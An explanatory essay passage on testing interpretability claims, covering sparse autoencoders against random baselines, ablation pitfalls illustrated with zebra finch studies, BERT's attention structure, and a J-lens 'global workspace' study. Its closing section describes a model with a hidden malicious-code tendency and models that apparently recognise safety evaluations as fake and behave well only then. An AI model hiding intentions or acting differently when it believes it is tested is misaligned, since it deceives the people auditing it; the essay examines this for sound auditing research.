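The patterns now point in new directions, but there are still only two of them, in the same amounts, so an autoencoder can find them much as it could before the multiplication. Real layers also perform other operations, but in experiments with small random networks, these seemed to leave the activity at least as easy to describe with a few patterns. The autoencoder may therefore find patterns that really are in the activity, but an observer would still be wrong to assume that training put them there.

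Explanation scores do sometimes separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in smaller models, and they cite earlier research in which the scores distinguished the two in single-layer models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language may be a special case, because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so an autoencoder can easily pick it out. An important idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

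They criticize the average scores, which can be high whether or not the features reflect anything the model learned. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Besides testing autoencoders on planted features, Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the network's activity. They tried fixing the encoder at its random starting values, fixing the decoder at its own, and limiting how far the decoder's directions could move from where they started.

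The autoencoders with limited movement did almost as well as ordinary ones. On a trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they reproduced 79% of the variation in the activity, against 85% for an ordinary autoencoder, and their explanations scored 0.87 against 0.90. They were also about as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

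This baseline is weaker than it sounds, because each random direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training. Two random directions in a space of this size are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees is a large step towards a useful direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variation and was clearly worse at editing facts, scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had explanations that scored above 0.7.

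So learning does seem to improve autoencoders. But some autoencoders with completely fixed directions did as well as ordinary ones on a test that looks for a single feature matching a concept, such as a person's profession. The autoencoders had more than 70,000 features, and among so many, a few will match almost any concept by chance, much as some of the salmon's voxels matched the photographs.

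The autoencoder's design also affects how many features it recovers. In the test with planted features, a design called TopK recovered 43% of them, far more than the other three designs. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while the others recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

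### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

If a feature reflects something definite in a network, an autoencoder retrained from different random weights should probably find it again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted two features as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

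GPT-2's predictions depended more on the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the autoencoder's version of the activity, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted text. They then did the same with four times as many unstable features, since those are active less often. Removing the stable features still worsened the predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to have less interesting explanations. About 39% of their explanations mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for the stable features.

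As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the network's activity in every run, which suggests that they weren't just noise. Each autoencoder may have found a different set of directions for the same real activity, much as two people could draw different grids on the same flat sheet, one with lines running north–south and east–west and the other with diagonal lines. An unstable feature can therefore have a convincing explanation and still reflect only one of several equally good ways to divide up that activity.

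## How can a claim about a part's function be tested?

A test of an explanation is most useful when a particular rival explanation would probably fail it. Suppose a researcher studying a language model with 144 attention heads finds one that attends strongly to people's names and makes the model more likely to repeat them, and claims that this head is for copying names. The example is invented, but researchers have encountered rival explanations much like the ones this researcher would have to rule out.

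### Would the same search find such a head anywhere?

The researcher picked the highest-scoring of 144 heads, but some head would have scored highest regardless. To find out whether the top head is special, the researcher can score every head in 20 networks with random weights and note the highest score in each. If training had made no difference, the trained network's top head would have a one in 21 chance of beating all 20, or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 comparisons are therefore enough to meet the usual standard of significance.

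This is a minimal test, although work with sparse autoencoders on random networks has shown that a method can fail it. The paper lists other null models for testing narrower questions. If the researcher randomises only the layer that contains the head and names still stand out there, the earlier layers may account for most of the result. The researcher can also repeat the search with an arbitrary list of words in place of the names. If the best head for "table", "green" and "seven" scores as well as the best head for names, the method would find a head "for" almost anything.

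### What should break, and what shouldn't?

Suppose that ablating the head makes the model worse at repeating names. The head might still copy every kind of word, or support the model's predictions in general. The researcher can separate these possibilities by deciding beforehand what should stay intact:

| Task | If the head copies names | If it copies any repeated word | If it supports prediction in general |
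|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a name | worse | worse | worse |
| Repeat a number | unchanged | worse | worse |
| Give the capital of France | unchanged | unchanged | worse |

The first row alone can't distinguish the three explanations. Another possibility is that the head makes the model more likely to produce *some* name without determining which one. To test this, the researcher can transplant the head's output from a sentence about Mary into one about Susan. If the head copies names, the model should become more likely to write "Mary".

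Even a vestige might pass some of these tests. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a network could keep an obsolete part while other parts cancel its effects. For example, the head might add 5 to the score for a name while a later part has learned to subtract 5, so that together they have no effect. If the researcher removes only the head, the later part still subtracts 5, and the model gets worse at repeating names.

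### The birds that recovered their song

An ablation can mislead in a similar way, as shown by the zebra finch experiments that Hu and colleagues compared with self-repair. An adult male sings a learned courtship song that hardly varies. Its timing seems to come from a brain area called HVC, which receives signals from another area called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif in five birds by injecting a drug into it on both sides of the brain. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were now variable and unstructured, like a young bird's babbling. The same dose injected just above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

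Nif does not seem to be necessary for producing the song. When the researchers permanently destroyed it in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with songs much like their old ones. They hadn't sung in between, so they couldn't have relearned the song by practising.

To see what happened in the meantime, the researchers recorded activity in HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. The activity fell immediately in the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif. The birds sang again after about an hour, and some of these songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had largely returned to its old pattern.

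Otchy and colleagues inferred that HVC can produce the song by itself but is adjusted to regular signals from Nif. In their computer model, HVC is a chain of cells that trigger one another. Without Nif, many cells don't receive enough input to fire, and the chain often breaks. If the cells gradually become easier to trigger, the chain works again.

They called a part like Nif *permissive* for singing because the behaviour depends on its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* part provides information or a calculation that the system can't get elsewhere. Nif may be instructive for something else, since it helps young birds learn songs by imitation. The team found a similar discrepancy in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill, but rats tested several days after losing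 the area could still perform it.

But recovery doesn't prove that a part did nothing important. *Methods matter* describes two areas that can each trigger eye movements in primates. Permanent damage to either one causes temporary problems, but damage to both causes lasting ones, so each can apparently compensate for the other. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that finches can also recover their songs after researchers permanently mute many of the inhibitory cells in HVC itself, though the disruption lasts one to three months. The type of intervention may matter too. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, briefly interfering with Nif's connections in HVC using light had no detectable effect on several measures of song in four birds.

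A neural network's weights don't readjust after an ordinary ablation, so the result resembles the sudden silencing of Nif more than the birds' later recovery. If later layers have adapted to a steady output from the name head, setting that output to zero could disrupt them even if the output contains no information about names. Replacing the output with its average value partly guards against this, because the later layers still receive a steady output. To mimic the birds' recovery more closely, the researcher could remove the head and briefly train the network on text in which no name occurs twice. If the network could then copy names again, the head was probably permissive, or the network had a backup.

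### Did the structure come before the ability?

Researchers can test checkpoints saved during training to see whether the model could copy names long before the head developed. If it could, the head can't be what first made copying possible. Saphra's example of a language model that suddenly improved at grammar came from the experiment she did with Chen and colleagues.

Researchers trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. To fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, it helps to look at "builds" and "ugly", which have direct grammatical connections to the missing word. Some attention heads specialise in these connections. One might link adjectives to nouns, for example, while another links verbs to their objects. They called this *syntactic attention structure*.

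They measured it by finding the best head for each kind of connection and calculating how often its strongest attention picked out the right word. They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one was acceptable. They counted the model as correct if it scored the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing would give about 50%.

They dated each sudden improvement to the step *t* with the largest value of

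[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If three successive scores are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.40, the value at the middle one is 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18. The formula finds where the curve bends upwards most sharply.

In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical ability began to rise sharply slightly later, while the loss was still falling. This order fits the idea that the structure made the ability possible, but some third change could have caused both.

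### What if the structure never develops?

To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the training, much as Leavitt and Morcos had done with selective neurons:

loss = usual loss + *λ* × attention between grammatically connected words

A positive *λ* suppresses the structure, and a negative one promotes it. These are the average results of three runs after 100,000 steps:

| Attention structure | Loss (lower is better) | General language tasks | Grammar |
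|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the suppression was lasting, the sudden improvement in grammar never happened, which is good evidence that the timing was not a coincidence. The researchers concluded that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities. This conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a score of 0.67 is still well above guessing, and they acknowledged that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

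Lasting suppression also made the model worse at predicting words and at general language tasks. Grammatically connected words often help predict each other, so the penalty may have withheld information the model needed for much more than grammar. A useful comparison would be a similar penalty on attention between other informative pairs of words.

Briefly suppressing the structure made the model slightly *better* at predicting words, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues attributed this to competition between the structure and another strategy, perhaps one that relied less on word order, which the model turned to after about 6,000 steps of suppression. Some early practice with this strategy seemed to help. The attention structure still developed if they lifted the suppression early enough, sometimes sooner than usual, but it never appeared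 in the usual way if they waited too long. The models turned out worst when they lifted the suppression while the other strategy was developing. A part can therefore help with one ability and interfere with something else.

The researcher with the name head could similarly penalise attention to earlier names throughout training. If the model still learned to copy names, it didn't need a head of this kind to do so. This wouldn't show why such heads develop. To test that, the researcher could train a model on text in which no name occurs twice, so that copying names has no benefit. If the head still appeared, copying names would not be the reason it developed.

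### Other starting weights and other sentences

The head might also be an accident of one training run. If the researcher trained ten models from different random weights, and all ten copied names but only one had a name head, the head would be one of several ways to copy names.

The researcher could also check whether models with stronger name heads copy names better. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison across training runs and found no correlation between attention structure and ability. That result alone would have suggested that the structure was a by-product. But when they promoted the structure, grammar improved suddenly before the structure had finished developing. They suggested that the structure only has to reach a certain threshold. If every ordinary model passes this threshold, the remaining differences in structure may not matter.

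Finally, the researcher's description of the head may be slightly wrong. On sentences about Mary and John, a head that attends to capitalised words would look like one that attends to names. The researcher can check by predicting what the head will do with lower-case names, with "Tuesday", and with names that weren't in the first tests, and then running those cases. If the description correctly predicts the head's failures as well as its successes, it is much less likely to have fit the results by luck.

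### From a result to an explanation

Hu and colleagues compared these problems with the history of neuroscience and proposed five principles:

1. **Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis.** A single head may be the wrong unit if several heads copy names together.
2. **Separate information that is present from information the system uses.** A probe might detect a name in activity that has no effect on the output.
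3. **Separate whether a part matters from what it does.** Nif mattered to the song at the moment of silencing, but apparently didn't specify it.
4. **Find out how the parts' roles fit together.** A list of parts and roles doesn't show which parts depend on which.
5. **Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of part.** Different models might use the same method with different heads.

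Before all five, they put a "Principle 0", that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

Their example for the fourth principle is a part of the mouse brain that prepares a movement during a delay. Activity in this area recovered quickly when researchers briefly silenced it in one half of the brain, but did not recover by the end of the delay when they silenced it in both halves. Either half could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one. The equivalent test in the language model would be to disable the name head and its suspected backup separately and then together.

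*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more concerned with what researchers should report. Its main steps are:

1. Specify the behaviour, the inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report how much the best explanation still gets wrong.
3. Check whether other explanations fit equally well, and if they do, report them all.
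4. Estimate the uncertainty, for example by varying the data, the random weights and the method of analysis.
5. Compare the result with suitable null models.
6. State how far the claim extends and which alternatives remain.

For the name head, this might produce a modest claim that the head helps to copy common English first names in short sentences, and that the evidence doesn't distinguish names from other capitalised words. The paper exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to find hypotheses to test.

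A pragmatist might reply that prediction and control are enough. If switching off the head stops a model from repeating patients' names, a hospital may not care whether the head is *for* names. The paper treats this view sympathetically and accepts that different purposes call for different explanations. But it adds that a useful result also needs an estimate of uncertainty and a comparison, since switching off some other head might have worked equally well. People also often use the word "for" to predict what a head will do on new inputs. Success on the old inputs doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold, as with the rival circuits for XOR.

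### Do language models have a global workspace?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026) made a much more ambitious claim about function. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space they can all read. The researchers argued that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something similar. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea through the thoughts that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. The research paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

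Gurnee and colleagues looked for the workspace with a method they called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token or a later one:

*J* = average of ∂(final layer) / ∂(this layer)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text. Combining *J* with the model's last step, which turns the final layer's output into scores for tokens, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" generally makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later. The "J-space" consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions.

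The method selects directions only by whether they make the model likely to produce particular words. The workspace theory predicts that the model can also activate these directions when instructed, reason with them and use them in many different tasks, but can do routine work without them.

The researchers tested this by swapping one direction for another. When they replaced "ant" with "spider" during a question about the number of legs, the model answered 8 instead of 6. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it misidentified the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but still continued the passage in Spanish. The claim about the name head also needed a prediction of what should stay intact. Suppressing the J-space more broadly likewise left most basic abilities intact but harmed complex reasoning.

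Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two developers of the brain theory. They called the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), but thought the first draft they saw had not established *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In later analyses, early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation. Holding a concept in mind also made the model moderately worse at arithmetic, which suggests that the J-space has limited capacity.

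Some of their other suggestions led to new experiments. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Ablating the direction for "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model said the name about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. This is quite specific evidence about what the early representation does.

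Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in the same collection of commentaries, distinguished three claims:

- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single, unified stream.
- The stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, with separate modules that all receive the same information.

They found strong evidence for the first claim but were not fully convinced of the second. The directions might become available in different ways and influence the model through different mechanisms. Their wide influence could also come from the search method, since we should expect the J-lens to find directions with large effects. They noted that researchers still cannot explain how information enters the supposed workspace.

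A good way to test this objection would be to compare the J-space with directions that have equally large average effects on the output but don't correspond to particular words. If those directions were just as widely influential, the J-space's broad influence would be much weaker evidence for a workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache write that the J-space appears in training because it is useful for flexible planning. This is a claim about selected-effect function, but the swaps and ablations only show what the directions contribute in the finished model. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after its later training, and found that this training added the assistant's "point of view" to the J-space. But the earlier model already had the space, so the comparison can't show why it first developed. To find out why, researchers would need an experiment like the one with BERT, such as suppressing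 the J-space from the start of training and testing whether the model learns to reason in some other way.

The theory predicted the result of a different training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and ablating the new representations removed most of the improvement. This supports the idea that the model uses some of the same representations for reporting and for silent reasoning.

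Independent researchers have begun to check the findings on other models. Neel Nanda replicated some of them on a model with publicly available weights, and *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary proposes a "local-global" test but reports no result for it. The model would see sequences such as AAAAB. After the four As, somebody who notices only the last few items expects another A, while somebody who has learned the whole pattern expects B. In people, learning the whole pattern seems to require consciousness. The test could show whether the model needs the J-space for the second kind of expectation but not the first.

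### What depends on the label in a safety assessment?

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for safety audits. In a model that others had trained to write malicious code, it revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick". This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew that the model had a hidden tendency. In an ordinary model, "trick" might reflect a plan to trick the user, or a response to signs that the user is attempting a trick. An auditor would need to intervene on the representation and check which explanation correctly predicted the effect.

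A developer would be on riskier ground citing the *absence* of such words as evidence that a model isn't planning to deceive anyone. This would be reasonable only if deceptive planning had to pass through the workspace and the J-lens could detect everything there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete. For example, its basic form misses concepts that need more than one token. If the representations are only a privileged set, as Butlin and colleagues think they might be, some planning could also happen outside them. The label "global workspace" could therefore make the absence of such words seem more reassuring than it is.

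The same problem arises with models that detect safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during an evaluation, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour. The model may have behaved well because it detected the test, which would be worrying. Or the removal may have disrupted something else that normally restrains the model's behaviour, much as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. A developer could compare the result with the effect of removing other, equally strong representations. The developer could also make the test realistic enough that the model no longer represents it as fake, and see whether the malicious behaviour appears without removing any representations.
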